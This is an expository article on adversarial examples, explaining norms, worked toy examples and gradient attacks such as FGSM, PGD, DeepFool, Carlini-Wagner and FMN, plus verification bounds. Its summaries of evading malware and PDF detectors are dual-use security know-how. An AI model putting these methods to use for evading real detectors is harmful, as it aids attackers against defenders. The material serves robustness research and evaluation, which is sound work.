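# How machine learning automates the search for adversarial examples

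## Adversarial examples and what an attacker can see

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has altered slightly, on purpose, so that the model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term. They took photographs that AlexNet, an image classifier of the time, had labelled correctly and changed them by amounts a viewer could hardly notice, after which AlexNet labelled the pictures "ostrich". Spam filters, malware detectors and speech recognisers have the same weakness. The attacker leaves the trained model alone and changes only what goes into it. (Tampering with the training data is a different attack, known as poisoning.)

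People were fooling learned classifiers well before 2013. Spammers misspelt tell-tale words and added words common in honest mail, and at the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004 John Graham-Cumming showed that one machine-learning spam filter could learn which words to add to a message to get it past another. Early research on such evasion dealt mostly with linear classifiers and a few other simple kinds. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) gave a search that works on any classifier with a differentiable score. The attacker computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes with each input value, and uses it to change the input in ways that lower the score. Biggio and colleagues used this search to get malicious PDF files past a detector. They looked for the most harmless-looking score they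 could reach within a set amount of change. Szegedy and colleagues, who attacked deep image networks also in 2013, looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. Most later attacks have one of these two aims.

### The definition and the two problems

A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of n numbers. For an image, these are usually pixel intensities rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The classifier computes a score for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. The correct class is y, and the perturbation δ is the altered input minus the original. The altered input x + δ is an adversarial example if δ is small, every value of x + δ stays within the permitted range, and the classifier's answer for x + δ is not y.

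The alteration has to be "small" because it must not change the right answer, a condition that is hard to write down. If a handwritten 3 is redrawn so much that it becomes a 7, a classifier that answers "7" has made no mistake. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018) expresses the condition through an "oracle" classifier, for images the human eye, whose answer has to stay the same. Nobody has a formula for the oracle, so the paper limits the size of δ instead. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses the same proxy and states that no measure of distance matches human perception perfectly. For files, the natural condition is that the file still works. Biggio and colleagues let their attacker add keywords to a PDF but never remove any, because removing an embedded object can corrupt the document.

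An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular one, such as "ostrich". *Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2020) treats both as one problem with a set of acceptable labels, which contains one label for a targeted attack and every wrong label for an untargeted one. The smallest untargeted perturbation is therefore the smallest of the minimum targeted perturbations for each wrong label, so perturbation sizes from the two kinds of attack are not comparable. The choice of target also matters in targeted attacks, so Carlini and Wagner report results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest.

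A minimum-norm attack addresses this problem:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to: the answer at x + δ is not y, and x + δ is a valid input.

Here ‖δ‖ is the norm, the chosen measure of the perturbation's size. A fixed-budget attack starts from a permitted size ε, the budget. In the form that *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses, with the limits on valid inputs added, the problem is:

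maximise loss(x + δ, y) subject to: ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and x + δ is a valid input.

The loss is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct class. An attacker maximises the loss because the predicted class changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient. But the attacker's goal is a wrong prediction, and a fixed-budget attack can raise the loss a good deal without changing the predicted class.

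An error exists within the budget exactly when the smallest perturbation that causes one is no larger than ε. Solving the minimum-norm problem once for an input therefore shows whether an error exists at any given budget. Doing so for many inputs gives a curve of robust accuracy (the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly) against ε. Measuring at only one budget can hide changes in how models rank. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) varied the budget for defended models that a public leaderboard ranks at one fixed budget. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, 17 defences moved by at least five places under the L2 norm. On ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, all ten models moved by at least two places under L-infinity.

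With either kind of attack, a perturbation that works gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest one, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exists, since a better search might have found one. In an early example, Biggio and colleagues' search often failed against neural networks because the networks' score was nearly flat around most malicious files, so the gradient gave the search almost no direction to follow. This made the networks look much harder to evade than the support vector machines (an older type of classifier) they also tested. When they added a term that pulled the search towards known harmless files, it succeeded against the networks far more often.

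### Four norms and one linear example

L0 counts the values that change. L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, L2 is the straight-line distance between the two inputs, and L-infinity is the largest single change. L0 suits an attacker who may change only a few pixels but by any amount, while L-infinity suits one who may change every pixel, but only slightly.

A classifier with two inputs, a and b, shows how much the choice matters. Its score is f(x) = 3a + 4b − 2, and it picks one class when the score is positive and the other when it is negative. The decision boundary is the line where f is zero. At the point (1, 1) the score is 5, so the attacker has to lower it by 5 to reach the boundary. For now, assume that a and b can take any value.

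A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, where w = (3, 4) is the list of weights and the dot means multiplying the entries pairwise and adding. The most that a perturbation of size 1 can change the score is, by definition, the dual norm of w. A perturbation of size s can change it by s times as much, and so the smallest size that reaches the boundary is

s = f(x) / (dual norm of w).

The dual of L2 is L2 itself, the dual of L-infinity is L1, and the dual of L1 is L-infinity. (In general the dual of Lp is Lq, with 1/p + 1/q = 1.)

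| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm of (3, 4) | Smallest size | Perturbation | New point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 5/5 = 1 | (−0.6, −0.8) | (0.4, 0.2) |
| L-infinity | 3 + 4 = 7 | 5/7, about 0.71 | (−5/7, −5/7) | (2/7, 2/7) |
| L1 | largest of 3 and 4 = 4 | 5/4 = 1.25 | (0, −1.25) | (1, −0.25) |

All three new points lie on the boundary, so the attacker has to go slightly further to cross it. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the general formulas and enlarges the final perturbation by 2 per cent to get across. Under L2, the best perturbation is proportional to the weights. Under L-infinity, every input moves by the full allowance and only the signs of the weights matter, while under L1 the whole change goes to the input with the largest weight. L0 has no dual norm because it ignores how large a change is, but in this example changing b alone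 is enough, so the smallest count is 1.

If a and b must stay between 0 and 1, as usual, the L2 and L-infinity solutions are still allowed. The L1 solution is not, because it needs b = −0.25. The attacker instead lowers b to 0, which leaves a score of 1, and then lowers a by 1/3. The L1 distance rises from 5/4 to 4/3 and the L0 distance from 1 to 2. Biggio and colleagues saw the same pattern in a real detector whose inputs were keyword counts, though the attacker could only raise them. Against a linear support vector machine, the search raised the count with the most useful weight, usually the count for the keyword /Linearized, until it reached its cap, and then moved to the next. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade detection.

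In this example, the fixed-budget problem gives the same direction but a different distance. Under L-infinity, a budget of ε lowers the score by at most 7ε. With ε = 0.5, the attack can lower the score only to 1.5 and fails, and with ε = 0.75 it can reach −0.25 and succeeds.

Real networks are nonlinear, but a linear approximation may be good enough near any one input. Balda and colleagues apply the dual-norm argument to that approximation, with the gradient in place of w, to estimate how large a perturbation has to be. The estimate holds strictly only for the approximation, so most serious attacks take many steps and recompute the gradient at each one.

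### Why many tiny changes add up

With two inputs, the attacker had to move each by 0.71 on a scale of 0 to 1, which is a large change. Slight changes can be enough when there are many inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start from the L-infinity case. If each of n inputs moves by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight, and the weights have average magnitude m, the score changes by ε × m × n. (In the example above, m is 3.5 and n is 2, which gives the 7ε.) The largest single change stays at ε however many inputs there are, but the effect on the score can grow in proportion to their number, provided the weights do not shrink as inputs are added.

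A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. Changing each by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, can change the score by about 590m, as much as changing 590 values from black to white. If random noise instead moves each value up or down by 1/255 with equal probability, the effects mostly cancel. With weights of equal magnitude, the typical change in the score is then about 1.5m, smaller by a factor of √n, or 388.

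Experimental results match the arithmetic. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 per cent. Moving every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction raised the error rate to 99 per cent, although a change of a quarter of the full range is visible. Szegedy and colleagues found that aimed perturbations averaging 0.058 per pixel (root mean square) made a small neural network misclassify every digit in the test, while random noise of 0.1, almost twice as large, caused no errors.

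Researchers disagree about whether the linear argument explains the weakness of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that it does, because designers build networks from nearly linear pieces to make them easy to train. Balda and colleagues note that later work has challenged this idea. The dispute matters little to an attacker, because the gradient is a good guide for changing the input either way.

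### Levels of access

How an attacker can search depends on what she can see. In a white-box attack she has the model itself, so one backward pass through the network gives her the slope of the loss with respect to each of the n inputs. In the two-input example, that pass gives her the slopes (3, 4).

A black-box attacker can see at best the model's outputs. If these include scores, she can still estimate slopes by changing one input slightly and comparing the scores. The model returns 5 for (1, 1) and 5.03 for (1.01, 1), so the first weight is 0.03 / 0.01 = 3, and one more query gives the second. For the colour image above, the same procedure would take 150,529 queries per estimate, so the main concern becomes using fewer queries.

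Often the attacker gets only a label. Almost any model can produce a score, as *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out, but deployed malware detectors often apply a threshold to it and report only "malicious" or "benign". Small trial steps from (1, 1) then reveal nothing, because the label does not change. Small steps can change the label near the decision boundary, which the attacker can find by repeatedly testing the midpoint between two points with different labels. She knows that (0, 0) belongs to the other class. The midpoint (0.5, 0.5) has the original label and (0.25, 0.25) has the other, so the boundary lies between them, and each further query halves the gap.

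Without querying the target, an attacker can train a substitute model, attack that, and hope the perturbation transfers, meaning that it also fools the target. This is one reason Carlini and Wagner consider it realistic, and not just cautious, to assume that the attacker has full access to the target.

Attackers also differ in what they know about a system, apart from their access to gradients or queries. Biggio and colleagues list the training data, the features that the system extracts from each file and the type of learning algorithm. Their "limited knowledge" attacker did not have the trained detector but knew its features and the type of algorithm, and trained a substitute on 100 files labelled by the target. She did almost as well as an attacker with full knowledge. An attacker who knew nothing about the system would presumably have done worse. Two attacks both called "black-box" may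 therefore differ a good deal in what the attacker knows.

### Automated attacks and learned attacks

A gradient search on a single image is automated but not learned. Someone writes the rule for each step, and the program carries it out with no further human judgement. The target's gradients reflect its training, but the attack program keeps nothing from earlier attacks, so it starts the ten-thousandth image with no more information than it had for the first. In a learned attack, experience with earlier inputs or models changes what the program does with the next.

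An attacker can use such experience to replace the search altogether. She can train a generator, a neural network that takes an input and outputs a perturbation, on many examples. The attack is then amortised, meaning that she trains the generator once and each new input takes little more computation than one pass through it. This saves computation overall only if she attacks enough inputs. If training takes as much computation as 100,000 ordinary searches, she needs roughly 100,000 inputs to break even.

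An attacker can also run a search on every input, using a rule learned from earlier attempts to choose the direction or size of each step, or the next edit to a file. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* is an early example, in which the attacker learns by trial and reward how to alter Windows programs so that a malware classifier labels them benign.

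A program can also work on the attack algorithm, either by writing new attacks or by choosing among existing ones. Scionis and colleagues measured a large pool of hand-written attacks on a set of models, then used a greedy procedure to divide a fixed number of queries among them, at each step adding the queries with the largest gain per query. They tested the resulting combinations on 13 defences that had not been used in the selection. Each attack in the pool was an ordinary search that kept nothing from earlier runs, and the procedure used the earlier measurements to decide which attacks to run and for how long.

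Substitute models fall between the two categories. The substitute learns to imitate the target, and the attacker can reuse it for any number of inputs, but she may search it with the same gradient method she would use on the target if she had access to it.

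## Finding the smallest change with the model's gradients

The minimum-norm problem requires the model to give a wrong answer at x + δ. The answer changes in jumps, so the model's gradients cannot directly guide a search for a δ that meets this constraint. White-box attacks differ mainly in what they replace the constraint with.

### A penalty for size: L-BFGS

Szegedy and colleagues moved the constraint into the quantity to minimise. For a chosen wrong label t, they looked for the δ that minimises

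c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t), with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The loss falls as the model assigns t a higher probability, and the constant c sets how heavily the perturbation's size is penalised. If c is too high, the perturbation is too small to change the label, and if c is too low, the label changes but the perturbation is larger than necessary. The attack therefore solves the problem for a series of values of c and keeps the smallest perturbation that works. For each value, it runs L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm that uses recent gradients to estimate how the slope is changing, until it stops making progress.

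This procedure would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex, with a single valley, but a neural network's loss has many valleys, so the result is only an approximation. The perturbations that fooled AlexNet were still small, averaging 0.0065 per pixel (root mean square) over 64 images, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

The search was slow, taking Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues more than 50 seconds per image on one CIFAR-10 network. That is acceptable for a demonstration but not for adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly attacks the model while training it.

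### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues wanted adversarial examples cheap enough for training, and reduced the search to one formula:

δ = ε × sign(gradient of loss(x, y)).

The method moves every input value by ε in the direction that raises the loss on the correct label. This is the L-infinity solution from the linear example with the gradient in place of the weights, and it is exact for a linear two-class model. It needs one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. With ε = 0.25, the same size of change that defeated the classifier of 3s and 7s, the method raised a neural network's error rate on handwritten digits to 89.4 per cent.

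The fast gradient sign method takes only one step and does not check whether the label has changed. Balda and colleagues replace the classifier with its linear approximation and look for a perturbation that is no larger than ε and also crosses the approximate boundary. Sometimes no perturbation does both, so an attack has to drop one condition. The fast gradient sign method keeps the size limit and moves as far toward the boundary as that limit allows, which may not be far enough to cross it. DeepFool, the next attack in this line, crosses the boundary however large a perturbation that requires.

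Trying several values of ε on each image does not fully fix the method, because ε only changes how far the input moves along the line set by the first gradient. Carlini and Wagner tried several values and reported the smallest that worked. For a random target label, they found a working value for 42 per cent of handwritten digits, 51 per cent of CIFAR-10 images and 2 per cent of ImageNet images.

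The natural fix is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each. Carlini and Wagner credit this iterative version to Kurakin and colleagues. At each step, the attack moves every value by a small amount α in the direction of the gradient's sign, then clips each value's total change to at most ε. With the same search over ε, it succeeded on all the digits and CIFAR-10 images and on 99 per cent of the ImageNet images. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which became the standard fixed-budget attack, developed from this method by adding randomness, usually a random starting point within the budget. "Projected" refers to the clipping, which returns the perturbation to the nearest point within the budget.

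### Stepping to the boundary: DeepFool

DeepFool drops the budget and heads for the decision boundary. Take a model with two classes and a score f whose sign gives the class. At the current point, DeepFool replaces f with its linear approximation and moves to the nearest point at which the approximation is zero. It then does the same from the new point. Under L2, each move is

−f(x) × ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²,

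where ∇f is the gradient of f. The attack stops when the label changes.

A circular boundary shows how the steps behave. Let f(a, b) = a² + b² − 1, so the boundary is the circle a² + b² = 1 and the score is positive outside it. The gradient is (2a, 2b). The nearest boundary point to (2, 0) is (1, 0), at a distance of 1. Steps that start from (2, 0) keep b at 0 because the gradient's second component is 2b.

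| Step | Score | Slope in a | Move | New point | Distance from (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | −3/4 = −0.75 | (1.25, 0) | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5625 | 2.5 | −0.225 | (1.025, 0) | 0.975 |
| 3 | 0.0506 | 2.05 | −0.0247 | (1.0003, 0) | 0.9997 |

The distance quickly approaches 1. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that, with two classes, DeepFool is a form of Newton's method for solving equations. In this example, each remaining error is less than half the square of the previous one.

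But no step ever crosses the circle, because the score curves upwards and its tangent reaches zero just outside. In exact arithmetic, the label would never change and the attack would never stop. Enlarging the final perturbation by 2 per cent solves this. After two steps, the enlarged perturbation is 0.975 × 1.02 = 0.9945, which still falls short of the circle. After three steps, it is 1.0197, which takes the point to (0.9803, 0), inside the circle. DeepFool's answer is then about 2 per cent above the true minimum.

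The circle is an easy case because from (2, 0) the gradient always points along the line to the nearest boundary point, which is not true for most boundaries. For example, if DeepFool starts from (2, 1) with the ellipse a² + 4b² = 4 as the boundary, its first step goes to (1.8, 0.6), and later steps settle near (1.727, 0.504), a distance of 0.566 from the start. The nearest point on the ellipse is about (1.665, 0.554), at a distance of 0.558. The line from the start to the nearest point must meet the boundary at a right angle, but DeepFool follows the gradients at the points it passes through, which point in slightly different directions. It stops when it reaches the boundary and does not move along it to shorten the perturbation.

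The loss in this example is only 1.5 per cent, but a real network's boundary can have several separate parts, and the slope at the starting point may lead away from the closest one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the algorithm greedy and do not guarantee that it finds the minimum.

With more than two classes, DeepFool makes a linear approximation to the boundary with each other class and steps to the nearest one. It can also use other norms if the L2 formula is replaced with the matching dual-norm formula. In tests it usually needed fewer than three steps. On the CIFAR-10 network mentioned above, its average L2 perturbation was 2.3 per cent of the size of the image, against 2.4 per cent for L-BFGS and 12 per cent for the fast gradient sign method. DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image, and the fast gradient sign method took 0.18.

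The comparison that produced the 12 per cent figure put the method at a disadvantage, because the method was designed for L-infinity. It also used one ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90 per cent of them, so many images were changed more than necessary. Under L-infinity, the gap narrowed to a factor of three, 0.8 per cent against 2.4.

### A better loss: Carlini and Wagner

DeepFool matched L-BFGS in a fraction of the time, which might suggest that both were close to the minimum. They were not. Carlini and Wagner went back to the penalty form and found much smaller perturbations by changing the loss. Their L2 attack minimises

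‖δ‖² + c × f(x + δ),

where f now measures how far the target label t is from winning:

f = max(highest logit among the other classes − logit of t, 0).

The logits are the network's raw scores, before its last layer (the softmax) turns them into probabilities. This is a margin loss. It is positive while another class leads, and zero from the moment t draws level. (In the full version, −κ replaces the 0. With κ above zero, the search continues until t leads by κ, which gives a more confident error and a larger perturbation.)

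The cut-off at zero makes the attack much less sensitive to c. On the circle, with b held at 0, the attack minimises (2 − a)² + c × max(a² − 1, 0). For c below 1, the solution is a = 2/(1 + c), which is still outside the circle. With c = 0.5, a is 1.33. For every c of 1 or more, the solution is a = 1, exactly on the boundary. Without the cut-off, the second term would keep falling as a moved inside the circle, and the solution would be a = 2/(1 + c) for all c. Then c = 3 would give a = 0.5, a perturbation of 1.5, and the solution would be on the boundary only for c = 1.

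Computing the loss from logits matters as much as the cut-off. Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on images of digits. With random targets, the margin loss succeeded every time when computed from logits, but only 44 per cent of the time when computed from probabilities. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss and the one used in earlier attacks, also succeeded every time, but it needed larger changes, with an average L2 size of 4.35 compared with 3.47 for the margin loss on logits.

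The reason is that a confident network's probabilities barely change near the original image and then change very fast. The average slope of the cross-entropy loss was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is hundreds of thousands of times too large by the end, so the search moves quickly towards the wrong label without keeping the change small. The target's logit, by contrast, rises almost in a straight line between the two images, so one value of c can work for the whole path.

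The same weakness in the older loss had made a defence look much better than it was. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's softened probabilities, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Carlini and Wagner found that it also made the logits roughly a hundred times larger. The probabilities then rounded to 0 or 1 in ordinary computer arithmetic, the gradient rounded to zero, and L-BFGS stopped because it had no direction to follow. L-BFGS worked again with the margin loss, so the fault lay in the older loss rather than the optimiser. Carlini and Wagner's own attack succeeded on every image, with perturbations only moderately larger than those for an undefended network.

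#### Keeping pixels in range

Each pixel has to stay between 0 and 1, and the simple ways of ensuring this interfere with the search. If the attack clips the image after every step, it disturbs optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. If it puts the clipping inside the loss, a pixel that has gone far past its limit has zero slope, and nothing brings it back. Carlini and Wagner write each pixel of the altered image in terms of a new variable w:

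altered pixel = ½ (tanh(w) + 1).

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so any value of w gives a valid pixel, and the attack can search over w without limits. A mid-grey pixel of 0.5 corresponds to w = 0, and a pixel of 0.9 to w of about 1.1. The method of keeping pixels valid mattered less than the choice of loss. For the margin loss and random targets, the average size of the perturbation was 3.47 with the change of variable, 3.41 with clipping after each step and 4.11 with clipping inside the loss.

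Image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, but the search treats them as continuous. Rounding the result can undo a very small perturbation. When it did, Carlini and Wagner changed one pixel value at a time until the attack worked again, and this never failed.

#### Choosing the constant

On the circle, every c of 1 or more has the same solution, but a gradient search may not reach it. If c is very large, the first steps follow whatever direction lowers f fastest, which may lead to a distant part of the boundary when there are many dimensions. In Carlini and Wagner's test on digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, though the perturbations were then larger.

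They therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that works, lowering c when the attack succeeds and raising it when it fails. In 70 per cent of cases, the smallest working c gave a perturbation within 5 per cent of the best that any c gave, and in 98 per cent of cases it was within 30 per cent. When comparing losses, they tried 20 values of c and ran 10,000 steps of Adam, a common optimiser with momentum, for each value. The attack can also start from several random points near the image to avoid getting stuck in one local minimum.

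Carlini and Wagner's attack found much smaller changes than DeepFool. With the easiest target label for each image, its changes had an average L2 size of 0.17 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool, and 1.36 on digits, compared with 2.11. For untargeted attacks on ImageNet, the averages were 0.32 and 0.91. DeepFool's agreement with L-BFGS had therefore shown only that those two attacks stopped at similar distances. Carlini and Wagner said their search was 10 to 100 times slower than most earlier L2 and L-infinity attacks.

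### Letting the radius move: DDN and FMN

Most of that time goes into repeating the whole search for each c. The constant is needed only because the attack minimises a single sum that has to balance keeping the perturbation small against causing an error. Decoupled direction and norm (DDN), which handles only L2, separates these aims. It uses the gradient to turn the perturbation towards an error and a separate rule to shorten it after a success or lengthen it after a failure. One run of a fixed number of steps replaces the search over c, and the attack returns the smallest perturbation that worked. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018), DDN gives results comparable to those of the best L2 attacks of the time in far fewer iterations. The method also came first for untargeted attacks in a 2018 competition in which the attackers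 could not see inside the target models.

The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) extends the idea to L0, L1 and L-infinity. Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *HO-FMN*, restate the algorithm in a more general form. It treats the radius ε as a quantity to minimise:

minimise ε subject to: ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, the answer at x + δ is wrong, and x + δ is a valid input.

In each iteration, the attack first checks whether the current point is an adversarial example. If it is, the attack multiplies ε by 1 − γ, and if not, by 1 + γ. The attack then takes a gradient step that lowers the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class, and pulls the result back inside the ball of radius ε and the permitted pixel range. γ starts at 0.05, and both γ and the length of the gradient step decline towards the end of the run. After a set number of iterations, the attack returns the smallest successful perturbation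 it has found.

In the circle example, suppose the ball's radius has reached 1.1 and the point is at (0.9, 0), inside the circle. The attack has succeeded, so the radius falls to 1.045. The attack pulls the point back to (0.955, 0), which is still inside the circle, so the radius falls again, to 0.993. This moves the point to (1.007, 0), outside the circle, so the radius grows to 1.042. If γ stayed at 0.05 and each gradient step were long enough to reach the edge of the ball, the radius would keep moving between about 0.99 and 1.04. As γ declines, these swings narrow around 1.

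Unlike DeepFool, FMN keeps searching after it first crosses the boundary. Each time it shrinks the radius, it pulls the point back toward the original input, and the next gradient step may cross the boundary at a different, closer place. FMN isn't guaranteed to find the smallest possible change, because each step is local.

The original FMN uses a DeepFool-style estimate of the distance to the boundary to set the radius early in the run. Mura and colleagues dropped this estimate because it could require computing an extra gradient with other losses. In preliminary tests, they found that it speeds up the first steps but has little effect on the final result. FMN users still have to choose the loss, optimiser and step sizes. The best settings differ between models, so Mura and colleagues tuned them automatically.

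### What changes when the budget is fixed

FMN's gradient step is close to a step of projected gradient descent (PGD). Unlike FMN, PGD keeps the radius fixed, so it does not search for a smaller perturbation after finding one that succeeds.

With an L2 budget of 1.5 on the circle, PGD again starts from (2, 0) and lowers the score by moving left at each step. It continues past the boundary until it uses up the budget at (0.5, 0), so the perturbation has size 1.5 although 1 would have been enough. With a budget of 0.9, the attack reaches only (1.1, 0) and fails. Neither run gives the distance to the boundary. An attacker could find it with a binary search over budgets, but narrowing a range of 0 to 2 down to 0.002 would take ten runs of PGD.

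PGD is still a reasonable way to test whether an error exists within 8/255, since it spends every step at that budget. Its search rule can also be used to find the smallest change. Scionis and colleagues took auto-projected gradient descent (APGD), a version of PGD that sets its own step sizes and is part of the test suite AutoAttack, and gave it a radius that shrinks and grows as in FMN. For L2 and L-infinity, they changed only the handling of the radius and the steps that depend on it. The resulting minimum-norm attack finishes in one run.

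### How the norm shapes the search

L2 suits gradient methods because it changes smoothly with every input value. The other norms do not, and each calls for its own repair.

Carlini and Wagner found that when they put the L-infinity norm directly into the penalty, gradient descent reduced the largest change while others grew to replace it, so the search oscillated. They instead penalized every change above a threshold. When all changes are below the threshold, the attack lowers it by a tenth and runs again. The resulting perturbations were about as small as those from iterative gradient sign. On CIFAR-10, their attack's average perturbation was smaller for random targets (0.013 versus 0.014) but larger for the easiest target (0.0092 versus 0.0078).

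L0 has no useful slope, since a pixel counts as changed however small the change. An early attack looked for the best pair of values to change at each step, which on ImageNet would mean checking about 2³⁶ pairs. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack instead eliminates pixels one at a time. It runs their L2 attack on all pixels, estimates how much each pixel's change contributed, freezes the least useful pixel at its original value, and repeats until the L2 attack fails. With random targets on CIFAR-10, it changed an average of 13 pixels out of 1,024. But it has to solve a new L2 problem in each round, and the remaining set of pixels may not be the smallest one because the attack never unfreezes a pixel.

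Sigma-zero attacks the count itself. It replaces the count with a smooth function in which each change δᵢ contributes

δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ).

With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 contributes 0.996 and a change of 0.01 contributes 0.09, so the sum roughly counts the large changes but has a slope that gradient descent can follow. The attack minimises this sum together with a margin loss. After each gradient step, it sets changes below a threshold to zero. The threshold rises after a success and falls after a failure, much like the radius in FMN. The attack runs for a set number of steps and keeps the sparsest perturbation that worked. Scionis and colleagues' procedure for dividing 4,000 passes per image among L0 attacks gave 3,200 to sigma-zero and 200 to FMN. Three quarters of sigma-zero's share went to restarts from random points, which suggests that a single run often misses the sparsest solution.

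#### Does an L1 attack need large changes?

L1 lies between these cases. In the two-input example, the best L1 perturbation put the whole change on the input with the largest weight, and L1 attacks on real networks also tend to make a few large changes. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested how much the attacks depend on these large changes by keeping the L1 budget and capping the change to any single value. They ran three attacks, including the L1 versions of APGD and FMN, on six ordinary image classifiers.

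The ImageNet budget was 20, which an attacker could use up by moving 20 values across the full range from 0 to 1. If each value can change by at most 4/255, she has to spread the budget over at least 1,275 values. If the network were linear, this cap would reduce the attack's effect per unit of budget by the difference between the average slope of the best 20 values and that of the best 1,275.

Capping the size of each change lowered the success rate only slightly. In all 18 combinations of attack and classifier, a cap of 32/255 or tighter kept at least 95 per cent of the uncapped success rate. The median was 97 per cent, while the largest single change fell by a median of 80 per cent. On ImageNet, APGD fooled a standard network on 89 per cent of images without a cap and on 85 per cent with a cap of 4/255. Shirian and colleagues also compared perturbations of equal L1 size on that network.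 The cap lowered the typical largest change from 0.457 to 0.016 and raised the effective number of changed values from 215 to about 1,770. So although the L1 norm favours a few large changes, attacks on these models can succeed without them. Either many values have slopes close to the steepest, or large changes soon lose their effect because the network is not linear. The study does not distinguish between these explanations.

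The cap on perturbation size has to be applied during the search. When Shirian and colleagues ran the attacks without a cap and then clipped the finished perturbations to 16/255, APGD's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 47 per cent, compared with 92 per cent when the attack respected the cap at every step. FMN's success rate dropped from 92 per cent to 4 per cent when the cap was applied only at the end. The drop is probably larger for FMN because it stops just past the decision boundary, where almost any clipping moves the input back across.

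In some cases the cap raised the success rate. Against one ImageNet model, APGD succeeded on 63.5 per cent of images with no cap and on 78.75 per cent with a cap of 32/255. The uncapped search could also have used any perturbation that meets the cap, so it must have missed many adversarial examples within its budget.

Models trained to resist attack gave mixed results. For two models trained against L-infinity perturbations, APGD kept 95 per cent of its success only without a cap. This makes some sense because such training protects a model against the small, widespread changes that a cap forces the attacker to make.

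### Cost in passes through the model

An attack's running time depends on the hardware and on how well the code is written. Carlini and Wagner declined to publish exact times because they had sped up some of their attacks by running hundreds of images in parallel but had not sped up others. Counting forward and backward passes gives a fairer comparison, and most of these attacks use one of each per step.

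| Attack | Passes per step | Steps | Passes per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| DeepFool, 10 classes | 11 | about 3 | about 33 |
| PGD at one budget | 2 | 100 | 200 |
| DDN, FMN or sigma-zero | 2 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 2 | 20 × 10,000 | 400,000 |

DeepFool needs a backward pass for every class, so each step takes more computation as the number of classes grows. The figure for PGD is based on the number of steps in the L1 study, and the 500 steps for DDN, FMN and sigma-zero are the limit that Scionis and colleagues set. Nobody seems to have published a count for L-BFGS, but in tests by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues it took at least 30 times as long as DeepFool.

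Attackers can often use fewer passes than the table suggests. In 92 per cent of Carlini and Wagner's runs, Adam came within 5 per cent of its final result within 1,000 steps, and stopping there would cut their total to 40,000 passes. Scionis and colleagues' procedure limited some attacks to 100 to 200 passes because further steps rarely improved the result.

These differences matter mainly when measuring a model on a whole test set, since even in 2016 no attack took longer than a few minutes on one image. By the table's figures, 10,000 images take 10 million passes with FMN and 4 billion with Carlini and Wagner's attack.

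## How close attacks come to the true minimum

Carlini and Wagner's attack found much smaller perturbations than DeepFool, but a better search might find even smaller ones. An attack gives only an upper bound on the size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error. A lower bound requires a verifier, a program that analyzes all perturbations up to a given size at once. If it proves that none causes an error, that size is a lower bound on the minimum.

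### Closing in from both sides

A network with two hidden neurons shows how the two bounds work. Let a and b be the changes to its two inputs, with their size measured in L-infinity, and let the score be

f = 2 − ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a − b).

The ReLU function, used in most image networks, returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. The unaltered input has a score of 2, and the answer changes when the score falls below zero. Suppose an attack returns the change (1.2, 0.4). The neurons then output 1.6 and 0.8, so the score falls to −0.4 and the minimum is at most 1.2.

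To get a lower bound, a verifier takes a radius r and calculates how low the score could fall while a and b both stay between −r and r. The crudest method treats the neurons separately. Each can output at most 2r, so the score is at least 2 − 4r. This is positive for every r below 0.5, so no change smaller than 0.5 can cause an error. The bound is valid but loose, because the first neuron outputs 2r only when b = r and the second only when b = −r, so they can't both do so at once.

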